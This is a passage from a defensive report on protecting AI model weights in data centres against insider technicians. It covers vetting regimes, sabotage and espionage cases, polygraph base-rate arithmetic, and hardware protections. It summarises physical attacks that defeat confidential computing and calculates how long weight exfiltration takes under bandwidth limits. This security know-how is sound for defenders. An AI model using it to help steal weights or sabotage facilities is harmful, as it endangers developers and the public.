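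This combination would suit the firms that supply a data centre's guards, and something similar could work for chiller engineers and server technicians. It leaves a gap, however, because guards employed directly by the site's owner can open the same doors but generally don't need a licence.

Neither the licence nor the accreditation is designed to find foreign agents. The government's Accreditation Check, used mainly in aviation, comes closer because officials also search security records. Britain declared data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which strengthens the case for offering them a similar check but doesn't automatically entitle them to have their technicians vetted.

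### Sabotage at Doel 4

None of these checks guarantees that a vetted worker will behave. On 5 August 2014, somebody at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine of its fourth reactor. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. No radiation escaped, but the damage cost more than €100 million, and the reactor stayed off until December.

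Belgian investigators treated the incident at the plant as sabotage by an insider. The workers with access to that part of the plant had passed security screening. The authorities have never publicly identified who did it. The operator responded by adding cameras and requiring people to enter certain areas in pairs.

The saboteur did not need to reach the reactor because the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, much as chillers and generators are outside a data hall. Someone in a data centre's plant room could similarly drain the coolant from a hall of accelerators, and the developer could lose weeks of training even if it lost no model weights.

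Doel also shows how quickly a check can go out of date. A contractor's technician passed screening to work there, then left for Syria a few years later, in 2012, to join jihadist fighters. He had gone long before the sabotage, so his case doesn't explain it.

The incident at Doel doesn't prove that the vetting was useless, because nobody knows how many dangerous applicants it kept out. It does show that screening can't replace cameras and having a second person present, particularly where a single valve can shut down the site. The vetting also did little to help identify the culprit afterwards, since every suspect had passed the same checks.

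### When the law expires

Government checks can also disappear. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which by 2023 covered about 3,200 high-risk American sites. Site owners had to confirm the identity, criminal history and right to work of people with access to sensitive areas. They also had to have those people checked for terrorist ties, which required the government's watchlist.

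The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted to extend it, but a senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and two years later Congress still hadn't revived the programme. After the expiry, plant owners could still search court records and telephone former employers, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, could no longer check names against the watchlist for them. The agency had been receiving about 9,000 names a month.

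No known attack followed from the lapse, but attacks on chemical plants are so rare that this proves little. During the lapse, the plants lost the one check they couldn't do themselves. The same could happen to AI developers if their vetting depended on NSPM-11, because a later president can withdraw a memorandum. NSPM-11 itself rescinded and replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security. A permanent statute like the one that gives nuclear plants access to FBI records would be safer. Developers should also keep their own checks strong enough to rely on alone if government vetting lapses for a while.

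Under the chemical programme, the agency also didn't routinely tell a plant when it found a match, because a warning might spoil a police investigation. A technician could therefore remain at work while officials watched him. That may sometimes be the right choice for the police, but it is dangerous at a site where someone could copy terabytes in an afternoon. Any agreement between an intelligence agency and a developer should specify when the agency must warn the site, even if it can't explain why.

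### Vetting the engineer before the board breaks

Congress could pass a vetting law for AI sites modelled on the nuclear one, with an added search for foreign intelligence contacts. Under such a law, the manufacturer of the failed accelerator board would put forward perhaps a dozen engineers months in advance. They would consent, give fingerprints and complete the checks. An agency would search its own files and tell the cloud provider whether it had concerns. The provider would decide which engineers to put on its list.

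An engineer who visits four times a year would be somewhat difficult to accommodate under the nuclear rule, because a worker who spends more than 30 days outside an approved vetting programme loses unescorted access. The manufacturer could run its own programme between visits and let the provider audit it. Otherwise, the provider would have to update the checks each time the engineer returned. The nuclear rule makes this fairly quick for absences of up to a year, since the operator has five working days after restoring his access to finish checking his recent employment.

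If the engineer came from abroad, the provider would also have to confirm his immigration status. In February 2026 guidance, the NRC notes that the federal immigration database may show a visitor as ineligible for employment even when he may lawfully visit on business. The guidance lets operators weigh other evidence, including when the need is urgent. A data centre would need a similar rule, or it could turn away the only person who can fix the machine because of a software check.

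When the board fails, a listed engineer could arrive the same day and, if the provider allowed it, work without an escort. If listed engineers did most of the repairs, the site would need far fewer escorts. If no listed engineer were available, the provider could escort an unlisted one whom no other site had refused.

The provider might still want somebody to watch the listed engineer, because the checks wouldn't have covered the replacement board in his bag. They would have confirmed his identity, that he has no disqualifying record and that no agency has reported a concern.

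## Designing facilities that need less trust in staff

A thoroughly vetted engineer can still bring in a tampered board without knowing it, and some dishonest people pass every check. Some security engineers therefore plan for a hostile technician from the start. They try to design the building and its machines so that such a person can't read the model weights, carry them away or shut down more than a small part of the site.

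This approach doesn't require a sponsor, an intelligence agency's files or the cooperation of a chiller-repair firm, so it suits sites where many companies employ the staff. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also rated it highly, ranking confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Background checks did not make the top ten. These rankings call for some caution because Irregular, the security firm that helped design the workshop, has also worked with Anthropic on confidential computing.

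### Keeping the weights encrypted

Ideally, model weights would be decrypted only inside the accelerator. Encrypting stored files and network traffic is routine, but the memory of a running machine is much harder to protect.

Confidential computing is the main commercial method for reducing the trust a facility must place in its staff. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on one recent generation of accelerators. The server's main processor encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, and the hardware detects attempts to alter that memory. The machine also produces a signed record, called an attestation, of the software it has loaded, so the developer can check the machine before sending it anything. Confidential computing protects the weights in the main processor, in the accelerators and on the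 links between them.

The technology improves security most against remote administrators. An administrator with full control of the operating system can still switch the server off but should no longer be able to copy the weights. Anthropic describes the technology as one part of its efforts to secure its models. NVIDIA goes further and claims that a developer can keep exclusive control of its weights on machines in a customer's own building.

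Somebody still has to control the decryption key. With the two-way split described earlier, the key is lost if either custodian loses their half. A threshold scheme avoids this. To split a key K among five custodians so that any three can recover it, software picks random numbers a and b and draws the curve:

y = K + ax + bx²

Each custodian receives one point on the curve, with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Three points are enough to work out the curve, and therefore K. Because any two points are consistent with every possible key, they reveal nothing about K. A thief would have to corrupt three custodians, none of whom needs to work in the building or know how to repair a server.

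### Cheap attacks from beside the machine

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the TEE.fail attack. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the attack uses equipment that costs less than $1,000 and can extract secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two companies' current forms of confidential computing. NVIDIA's version relies on TDX and SEV-SNP, so the researchers could also defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's accelerators. A developer might then send its model weights to a machine that only appeared to be protected.

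*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that the attack affects recent processors, including Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and the newer Xeon 6. Earlier attacks that year worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

A cheaper attack followed in September 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google carried it out with hardware costing under $200. The attacker needs brief access to the server and control of its software. On Intel's TDX, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestations. The attack also affects Intel's Scalable SGX and, to a lesser extent, AMD's SEV-SNP.

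Neither manufacturer denied the findings, but both replied that attacks requiring physical access fall outside the threats their products are meant to withstand. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for the 2025 attack. Software updates are unlikely to solve the problem. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the 2025 weaknesses requires changes to the processor itself, and SC Media reports that no simple software patch is feasible for the 2026 attack.

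*TEE Anchor* also points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are safer, because an attacker has to reach them first. Guarding the building helps against strangers but not against server technicians, whose job is to open the machines. Chipmakers rely on the data centre's operator to keep hostile people away from the hardware, but the operator may have bought that hardware to reduce its need to trust the people near it.

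A technician would still have to carry out the attack unnoticed in a working data hall. A site can make the newer attack harder by never letting the same person both administer a server and physically open it. The attacker would then need an accomplice or a separate way into the software.

### The hardware the SL5 Task Force wants

The SL5 Task Force concluded in March 2026 that commercial hardware was inadequate for its purposes, partly because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. If an attacker defeats the processor's protection, the accelerator's protection is in doubt too.

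They want accelerators that stay secure even when everything around them is compromised. Such an accelerator would:

- keep its keys in a dedicated secure part of the chip and use them to prove its identity
- block the host server from reading its sensitive memory, whatever software the host runs
- encrypt all data it sends to other accelerators
- run only signed code, including firmware signed by the manufacturer
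- detect tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data, and if necessary erase that data.

Signed code isn't enough on its own, because an attacker who controls the host could run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the firmware could enforce an approved sequence, or that programmers could merge many small operations into larger ones that they have checked for leaks.

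Developers have to negotiate with chipmakers years ahead to get these accelerators, because the security features must be in the design before it goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

Chipmakers are starting to build tamper protection into some products. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a family of chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back. If someone tampers with this layer or removes it, the chip won't start. AMD cautions that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof. The chips are intended for defence systems, networking and similar uses, not for training frontier models, and samples are due in the second half of 2027.

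An operator could put a whole server inside a tamper-responding enclosure. The walls typically contain a mesh of fine wires, and breaking the mesh triggers a circuit that erases the server's encryption keys. Ordinary repairs would also trigger it, so staff would have to shut the server down first and load new keys afterwards. A hostile technician could trigger it on purpose, which would protect the model weights but cause an outage. That outage is usually acceptable if it affects one server, but not if it affects a whole hall.

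The SL5 draft also requires shielded racks for systems that process the most sensitive models. The racks must reduce electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which cuts the power that escapes by a factor of ten billion. The shielding works only while the rack is shut and its seals are intact. A careless repair could ruin it without visible damage, so somebody qualified would need to test the rack after each repair.

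### Limiting what can leave

Designers can also make the weights too slow to send out. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that physically limits outgoing traffic from the Weight Enclaves. The limit would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. The time a thief needs is:

Time to send the weights = size in bits ÷ maximum outgoing bits per second

The table applies this to a two-terabyte model. It also shows how much text the same limit would allow, assuming four bytes for each token, or word fragment, that a language model writes.

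| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send 2 terabytes | Tokens the site could send each second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 310 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 3.1 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 31,000 |

These times assume that the thief uses the entire allowance, which would block the site's normal output and attract attention. Using only 1% of a one-megabit limit would take about 50 years. A thief might compress the weights first, so the operator should leave a generous margin.

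The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output the site needs to send. A research site might need to move huge files, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit could make it infeasible to train one model across several locations. They require anything above the limit to leave on encrypted physical media, which makes carrying the drives another sensitive job.

A network limit doesn't stop a technician from carrying a drive out in his pocket. Failed equipment is a particular concern because people expect it to leave the building. Lambda, a company that rents out AI computers, says its process for wiping customers' data meets NIST's "purge" standard. A site that trusts its staff less could destroy failed parts on the premises or leave them in place.

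Leaving faulty servers unrepaired indefinitely isn't realistic at a large cluster. The site with 100,000 accelerators described earlier has 12,500 servers and needs about 18 hands-on repairs a day. If each fault affected a different server and none were repaired, more than half the servers would be out of action within a year. Saving the repairs for one day a month is much more practical. About 4% of the servers would be waiting for repair by the end of each month, with an average of about 2% over the month, and outside engineers would visit 12 times a year instead of every day.

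Destroying accelerators may also cost less than it sounds. If one repair in five ended with a scrapped accelerator, the site would lose about 1.3% of its accelerators a year. It would also give up the manufacturer's analysis of why they failed, which could be a serious loss if a whole batch were faulty.

### Plant outside the computing rooms

Electricians and cooling engineers don't need to be near the weights for most of their work. An architect can put transformers, batteries, pumps and chillers in separate rooms with their own entrances, and run pipes and cables through sealed openings in the wall. Thiergart and colleagues require every such opening to preserve the secure perimeter. They also call for dedicated power conditioning so that an eavesdropper can't use the electricity supply to learn what the machines are doing.

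Liquid cooling makes the separation incomplete because the pipes have to reach the racks. Designers could put the valves and filters that need regular attention on the plant side of the wall, leaving only the final connections inside for cleared or thoroughly vetted technicians to maintain.

Moving the plant protects the weights but not the plant itself. According to TIME, a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the figure, but long waits for spare parts make it more plausible. TIME reports that Gladstone also warned that many components are made mainly or only in China and have multi-year order backlogs. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute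 for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the US government map these supply chains and discourage buying the components from China.

The best defence against a hostile plant engineer is to limit the damage one person can do. Two cooling plants, each with its own crew and each able to keep the accelerators from overheating alone, would prevent one person from stopping the whole site. This is expensive, and it works only if the plants don't share a control system, a water tank or a locked room that both crews can open.

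### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) applies these ideas to a whole facility. It proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. An inference site has to receive questions and send answers, so it would presumably need at least one diode each way. Engineers would check the most important components and the rules for exchanging data with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves.

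The facility would have only the features its purpose requires, with fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted physical access. RAND believes operators can build it now with proven technology, but recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation (Comer and Young, 2026), describes how to secure an AI data centre against a state and gives more idea of what such a site would mean for maintenance. Comer works at RAND, and the design is very similar, although the two may differ in detail. Comer and Young began with the losses the site had to prevent, listed the steps in its work and cut every step and feature it could do without. This left a custom facility with fixed software, no networking, minimal staff on site and restrictions on every physical item brought in. They compared it to a factory, and argued that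 adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

A facility with no networking and fixed software would need much less everyday maintenance. It would have no remote administrator and need fewer updates, although a serious flaw might remain until the next planned change. Spare boards, cables and diagnostic laptops would all count as physical inputs, so staff would have to check or exclude each one. Few people would be on site to make emergency repairs, so the facility would need plenty of spare capacity.

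Comer and Young also chose a service that tolerates delays and is available only intermittently, which could make maintenance much safer. If customers accept interruptions, the operator can shut down a hall, erase the weights and keys, and let engineers in while there is nothing to steal. A commercial chatbot with millions of users couldn't close for a day unless a duplicate site took over.

RAND accepts that the design's restrictions limit its general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a slightly odd choice if the service is intermittent, because an emergency could occur during maintenance, but a second site could provide cover. The design is also a poor fit for AI research, because researchers constantly change the software. It could protect a developer's most dangerous finished model while leaving the same weights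 exposed where researchers trained it.

### The people who remain

Someone still has to install the accelerators, test the shielded racks, replace a broken diode and load the keys. A technician could defeat the bandwidth limiter by fitting an unlimited cable beside it. Someone also has to write the fixed software, and a mistake or hidden flaw in it could last for years.

Designs that need less trust in staff shift some of that trust to the factories that make the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and to inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Testing a sample works well for finding a flaw that is in every chip, but it could easily miss a single altered board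 meant for one customer.

Reducing the number of trusted people is still worthwhile. In the earlier example, going from 50 trusted people to ten would lower the chance that at least one is compromised from 39% to about 10%, and the chance that at least two are compromised from 9% to about 0.4%.

However, an intelligence service that needs one of ten people can spend five times as much effort on each of them as it could on each of 50. If this raised each person's chance of being compromised from 1% to 5%, the two figures would return to about 40% and 9%. A smaller trusted group is therefore an improvement only if the site also protects its members better, for instance by keeping their names secret and vetting them more thoroughly than it could vet 50 people.

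### Whether existing sites can be rebuilt

Developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that mostly don't follow these designs. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone AI report, told TIME that dozens of sites could become "essentially stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the necessary level of security.

OpenAI disputed the report, saying that claims about weaknesses in its security appeared outdated and that it had a rigorous programme overseen by a board committee. It did not address whether its buildings could be altered. The report draws on a year of research, interviews with officials and data-centre operators, and a visit to one large company's data centre. This is reasonable evidence that serious weaknesses exist, but it doesn't show how many sites are beyond repair. Harris said only that some could be.

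Thiergart and colleagues make the more modest claim that operators can't add the slowest measures at short notice. An operator could install bandwidth limiters, split its keys and change its policy on failed boards within months. It could switch to better-protected accelerators at the next upgrade, since accelerators wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. Walls, shielding and the position of the cooling plant are much harder to change, particularly in a rented building shared with other customers.

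"Stranded" is probably too strong a word for most sites. A building that can't reach SL5 can still run less sensitive models, and an operator might be able to build one secure hall inside it. The warning is more persuasive for sites that developers intend to use for their most valuable models, because moving the plant rooms at the design stage costs far less than moving them after construction.

### The failed board in a sealed rack

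Suppose a server's board fails at a site built on these principles, with monthly maintenance days. The management software moves the work to a spare server and switches the faulty one off, so nobody opens the rack and the manufacturer's engineer doesn't come that day. The replacement board goes to a separate room, where the site's own staff inspect it.

On the next maintenance day, the operator shuts the hall down, and a custodian confirms that the machines hold no weights or keys. The engineer enters without his own laptop and replaces this board and any others that have failed. Two of the site's technicians watch him, test the shielding and put the old boards through a shredder. Each new accelerator must then pass checks that confirm its identity and that it is running approved firmware. Three of the five custodians, none of them on site, wait for those checks before releasing the key that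 lets the hall load the weights again.

A hostile engineer would find nothing to copy during this visit, but he could still damage a coolant connection so that it leaked a week later, or fit a device that the attestation can't detect because the device isn't part of the accelerator. The two technicians are there to notice such tampering, so the site has to trust their honesty and their knowledge of the hardware.

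## Does screening find the people who later betray trust?

A site trusts its maintenance technicians largely because they passed its checks. No public study seems to cover vetted data-centre staff who later stole or sabotaged something. The closest evidence is about Americans who spied, most of whom had passed government checks that are more thorough than a private company's.

### 209 Americans who spied

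The Defense Department set up a research centre on personnel security in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. The centre keeps a database of similar cases and has published four reports on it. The latest, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), analyses 209 people. Most passed protected information to a foreign government or tried to. The rest acted as unregistered foreign agents or broke export laws.

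According to Herbig's figures, 138 of the 209 people, about two-thirds, held a clearance when they began. Another 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. Among those who committed what she calls classic espionage, 72% held a clearance, and another 16% relied on a former clearance or an accomplice's access.

Most people with access to secrets have a clearance, so most people who betray secrets have one too, just as most drivers who crash have a licence. The two-thirds figure is therefore not the rate at which clearances fail. Known betrayal is very rare. Of the people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance at the time, or about 1.4 a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted roughly four million people eligible for access in 2015. That is about one known new spy a year for every three million cleared people.

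The share without clearances grew to 43% among those who began spying after 1990, and some of them held support jobs like the ones this report covers. Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a company that transcribed classified congressional testimony. He had no clearance and had been through drug rehabilitation after losing an earlier job at the FBI. In 1985 his work included tearing up classified pages and putting them in a dumpster in an open alley. He kept some of them and offered them to the Soviet Union. A basic check on support staff might have kept him out of the job, and a locked shredder might have stopped him from taking the pages.

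Herbig also lists one "laborer and escort" among the recent offenders, so staff who escort others can be a risk themselves. The description fits Roy Lynn Oakley, who worked for a contractor at a former uranium-enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He took pieces of enrichment equipment and in 2007 tried to sell them to France, but the buyer was an undercover FBI agent.

### When they turned

Vetting at hiring can detect a plan to spy only if the applicant already has one, as some have. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes while she was a graduate student, and she then spied from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency for about 17 years. It also recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets, which he eventually found at the State Department. The Washington Times (2008), reporting on an earlier study by Herbig, noted that nine of the 11 most recent spies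 had clearances. Three of those nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied, so a better investigation might have stopped them.

Most of the others seem to have turned later. More than half of the recent group were 40 or older when they began, an age by which most people have been working for many years. The Defense Human Resources Activity, the Pentagon agency that now houses the research centre, also concludes from its own cases, in *Espionage and Other Compromises of National Security 1975-2008*, that most offenders were trusted insiders and not foreign agents. They worked for contractors as well as for the government. In Britain, CPNI's *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013) examined about 120 cases from a range of organisations and found that only 6% involved someone who had joined in order to do harm.

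About 58% of the spies in Herbig's database volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 28%, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. The proposed search of intelligence files for AI staff could find some of the 28%, but a volunteer has no foreign contact to find until he approaches a foreign intelligence service.

Herbig judged each person's main motive from court records, press reports and books. The table counts people under a motive whether it was their only one or the most important of several.

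| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 (49%) |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 (25%) |
| Resentment, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 (13%) |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 (9%) |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (2%) |

Money is still the most common motive, but only by a small margin. That weakens the case for relying on credit checks, although they remain worthwhile. Nobody in the database who began spying after 1979 acted mainly under coercion, which is surprising given how often security guidance warns about blackmail. People who give in to threats may be harder to catch, or foreign services may find it easier to pay people than to threaten them.

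*Psychology of Espionage*, an article in the CIA's journal, names three conditions for entering espionage: personality problems, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. An interviewer may notice personality problems in an applicant, but the crisis may come ten years later, when a marriage ends or a debt falls due. The opportunity depends mostly on the workplace, so the site can control it without predicting how any employee will behave.

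### What a list of caught spies leaves out

Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly cases nobody has uncovered or made public. The missing spies probably differ from those in the database, because clumsy spies get caught sooner. The database is therefore likely to overstate how often spies are desperate, careless or visibly in debt.

Detection may well have improved, but the figures on how long people spied can't establish it yet. Of the people who began before 1980, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began after 1990. Herbig describes this drop as heartening. But someone who started in 2012 could not have completed five years by 2015, and anyone who started in the 1990s and was still undetected in 2015 isn't in the data. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes, became a Cuban agent in 1983, and the public learned about her only in 2013.

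The database also has no comparison group. At least a third of the 209 reportedly had trouble with debt before they began spying, but we can't tell how well debt predicts spying without knowing how many loyal colleagues were also in debt. Suppose it was one in ten, and that ten people in a workforce of 10,000 were spies. About three of the spies and 1,000 of the loyal staff would have debts, so a manager who investigated everyone in debt would find about one spy for every 300 people investigated.

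The effects of deterrence and rejection are even harder to observe. Someone who wanted to sell secrets but never applied because he expected investigators to find his contacts leaves no record. When the government refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether he would have become a spy or was an honest person with a difficult divorce.

Glenn Shriver is a rare case in the database of someone stopped before he was hired. Chinese intelligence officers befriended him in Shanghai, asked him outright to get them secrets, and paid him $70,000 while he applied for government jobs. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice, then applied to the CIA. During the application he lied about his contacts and his travel, and the FBI arrested him in June 2010. Herbig thinks the CIA had probably seen through him well before his final interviews. He never saw a classified document. The database includes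 him because prosecutors charged him, and would have left him out if the CIA had merely turned him down.

A fair test would compare similar people whom the government had vetted to different depths, following them for decades. Spies are so rare that even a comparison of a million people might produce too few cases to draw a conclusion.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some American agencies also use a polygraph, which records physical responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from these responses whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the clearest account of why it is so hard to find rare offenders this way. This review of the evidence was written for the Energy Department, which was using the test on staff at its nuclear laboratories.

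The review gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, take a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. Examiners must decide how suspicious a result has to be to count as a failure. With a sensitive threshold, 1,606 people fail, including eight of the ten spies. With a strict one, only 41 people fail, but eight spies pass.

The share of flagged people who are guilty follows from three numbers:

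Share of flagged people who are spies = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of spies in the workforce, s is the share of spies whom the test flags, and f is the share of loyal employees whom it flags by mistake. In the example, p is 0.001. The two thresholds give:

Sensitive threshold: (0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16) ≈ 0.5%

Strict threshold: (0.001 × 0.2) ÷ (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0039) ≈ 4.9%

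About 1 in 200 people who fail the sensitive test are spies, compared with about 1 in 20 who fail the strict one, so nearly everyone who fails either test is innocent.

This gets worse when the offence is rarer, because there are fewer spies to find but about as many loyal people taking the test, and so about as many false alarms. If the 10,000 employees include one spy instead of ten, the sensitive test still flags about 1,600 loyal employees. The table varies the number of spies and keeps the test's accuracy the same.

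| Spies among 10,000 employees | Share of flagged people who are spies, sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The top row has the same 1% rate as the earlier invented example of 50 people with access to the weights. In that group, the sensitive test would flag about eight loyal people. The site would lose a sixth of its most trusted staff if it dismissed everyone who failed.

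Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than this. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, in all of which examiners asked about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Only four came close to screening, where the examiner has no particular event to ask about and so must ask general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information. A trained spy may also know how to distort the results. Cuban intelligence had Montes and Velazquez practise on polygraphs during their training.

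Medicine often handles the same problem by giving everyone a cheap test and then giving a better one to those who test positive. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine security checks this way, but found no serious research on it. If everyone who failed the sensitive test took a second one that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both. Spies would then make up 2.4% of those who failed, up from 0.5%, but there would still be about 40 loyal employees for each spy. The gain would be smaller if both tests measured nervousness, because they would make many of the same mistakes.

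The committee concluded that if agencies used polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. This occasionally works, as it did with Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia. He did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. The result led to surveillance and a review of his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him 13 months later.

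The same arithmetic applies to a credit alert, an interviewer's hunch or software that looks for unusual behaviour. It matters less for checks whose results investigators can resolve quickly. For example, if a technician's fingerprints are on file under another name, a few phone calls will usually settle whether there is an innocent explanation, but they cannot settle whether a technician who seems nervous is a spy.

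### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden is the best-known cleared computer administrator to turn against his employer. He worked for the CIA until 2009 and then for contractors at the National Security Agency, where he administered systems in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists many classified documents about American surveillance. Herbig discusses him but doesn't count him among the 209, because he fled abroad and no court has tried him.

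The House intelligence committee's two-year *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor Edward Snowden* (2016) concluded that he had taken about 1.5 million documents. By its account, he began downloading them in bulk in the summer of 2012, about two weeks after a manager reprimanded him in a workplace dispute. He copied files automatically with ordinary software and used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' network drives. Snowden and some of the journalists who worked with him dispute much of the committee's account of his character and motives.

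Snowden's vetting was imperfect. According to the committee, the CIA put a warning in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database after he left, but the NSA had already checked his entry and the database didn't alert it to the change. USIS, a private company, carried out his last reinvestigation in 2011. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management told a Senate hearing in June 2013 that there might have been problems with it. The Justice Department later alleged that USIS had passed off at least 665,000 incomplete investigations as finished, and the company settled the claim. The allegation concerned the company's general practice and doesn't establish whether Snowden's reinvestigation was incomplete.

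A better investigation in 2011 might have uncovered Edward Snowden's trouble at the CIA and led an official to refuse him a security clearance, but it could not have uncovered his downloads, which began the following year. He also doesn't fit the profile that investigators mostly look for, because he wasn't selling anything and said that he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance. An American appeals court found in 2020 that one of the programmes he revealed, the bulk collection of telephone records, had been unlawful.

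An AI developer could easily face someone similar. A technician might come to believe that a model was too dangerous to exist, or that the public deserved a copy of it, and either belief could lead him to act against his employer. Neither belief would appear in a credit report or an intelligence file, and he might not have held it when he was hired. Screening out people with strong opinions about AI would probably exclude many of the developer's most conscientious staff along with the occasional saboteur.

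### Nathan Laatsch

A more recent case is that of Nathan Laatsch, who joined the Defense Intelligence Agency as a civilian in 2019. He held a Top Secret clearance and worked as an IT specialist in the agency's Insider Threat Division, which looks for disloyal staff, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*.

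In March 2025 Laatsch sent an email that attacked the Trump administration and offered classified information to a "friendly foreign government", according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. The FBI received a tip, and an undercover agent posed as that government's representative. *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that Laatsch then transcribed classified material at his workstation, put it on a thumb drive and left the drive in a public park in northern Virginia. In May he carried more material out of the building in his clothing. He wanted citizenship of the other country and said that he didn't need "material compensation".

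The FBI arrested him on 29 May 2025. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information, and a judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

His job presumably taught him a lot about how the agency monitors its staff, which may be why he transcribed material instead of copying files. He had passed the government's most thorough standard background investigation, and nothing in the public account suggests that vetting raised any concern about him in the six years that followed. The investigation into him began because the FBI learned that he had written to someone. If he had approached a foreign intelligence service that kept the contact secret, he might still be working at the agency.

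Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician who posted secret documents online, likewise held a Top Secret clearance. These three cases show that a cleared administrator can do enormous damage in a short time, but not how often vetting fails, because the thousands who do their jobs honestly don't make the news. Herbig's data also suggest that the authorities usually catch such people through surveillance and tips. These made up about 60% of the known methods of detection, although officials often conceal how they found someone.

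### The nuclear specialists' warning

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security at Harvard and Stanford, collected insider cases from many fields in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). One of their ten lessons is that managers shouldn't assume background checks will solve the problem.

Screening often misses warning signs, and many insiders show none when they are hired. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow. Leonid Smirnov had worked for years at a Russian nuclear plant before he stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He took it in amounts small enough to pass as ordinary processing losses.

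The second reason is that even an honest employee can become an insider if somebody threatens his family. In December 2004 a gang went to the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast and held their families hostage. The two men went to work as usual the next day and helped the gang take £26.5 million. No background check could have prevented this, because there was nothing wrong with either of them. Coercion is almost absent from Herbig's recent cases, but a spy usually has to keep cooperating for years and has many chances to ask for help. This kind of robbery takes only a day or two, and so would the theft of model weights.

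Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security had failed, so their guide, like a list of caught spies, can't be used to estimate how often checks succeed. Their narrower claim is that managers are wrong to treat a completed check as proof of loyalty and relax their other precautions. The sabotage at Doel 4 by someone who had passed screening supports this claim.

### What vetting can still do

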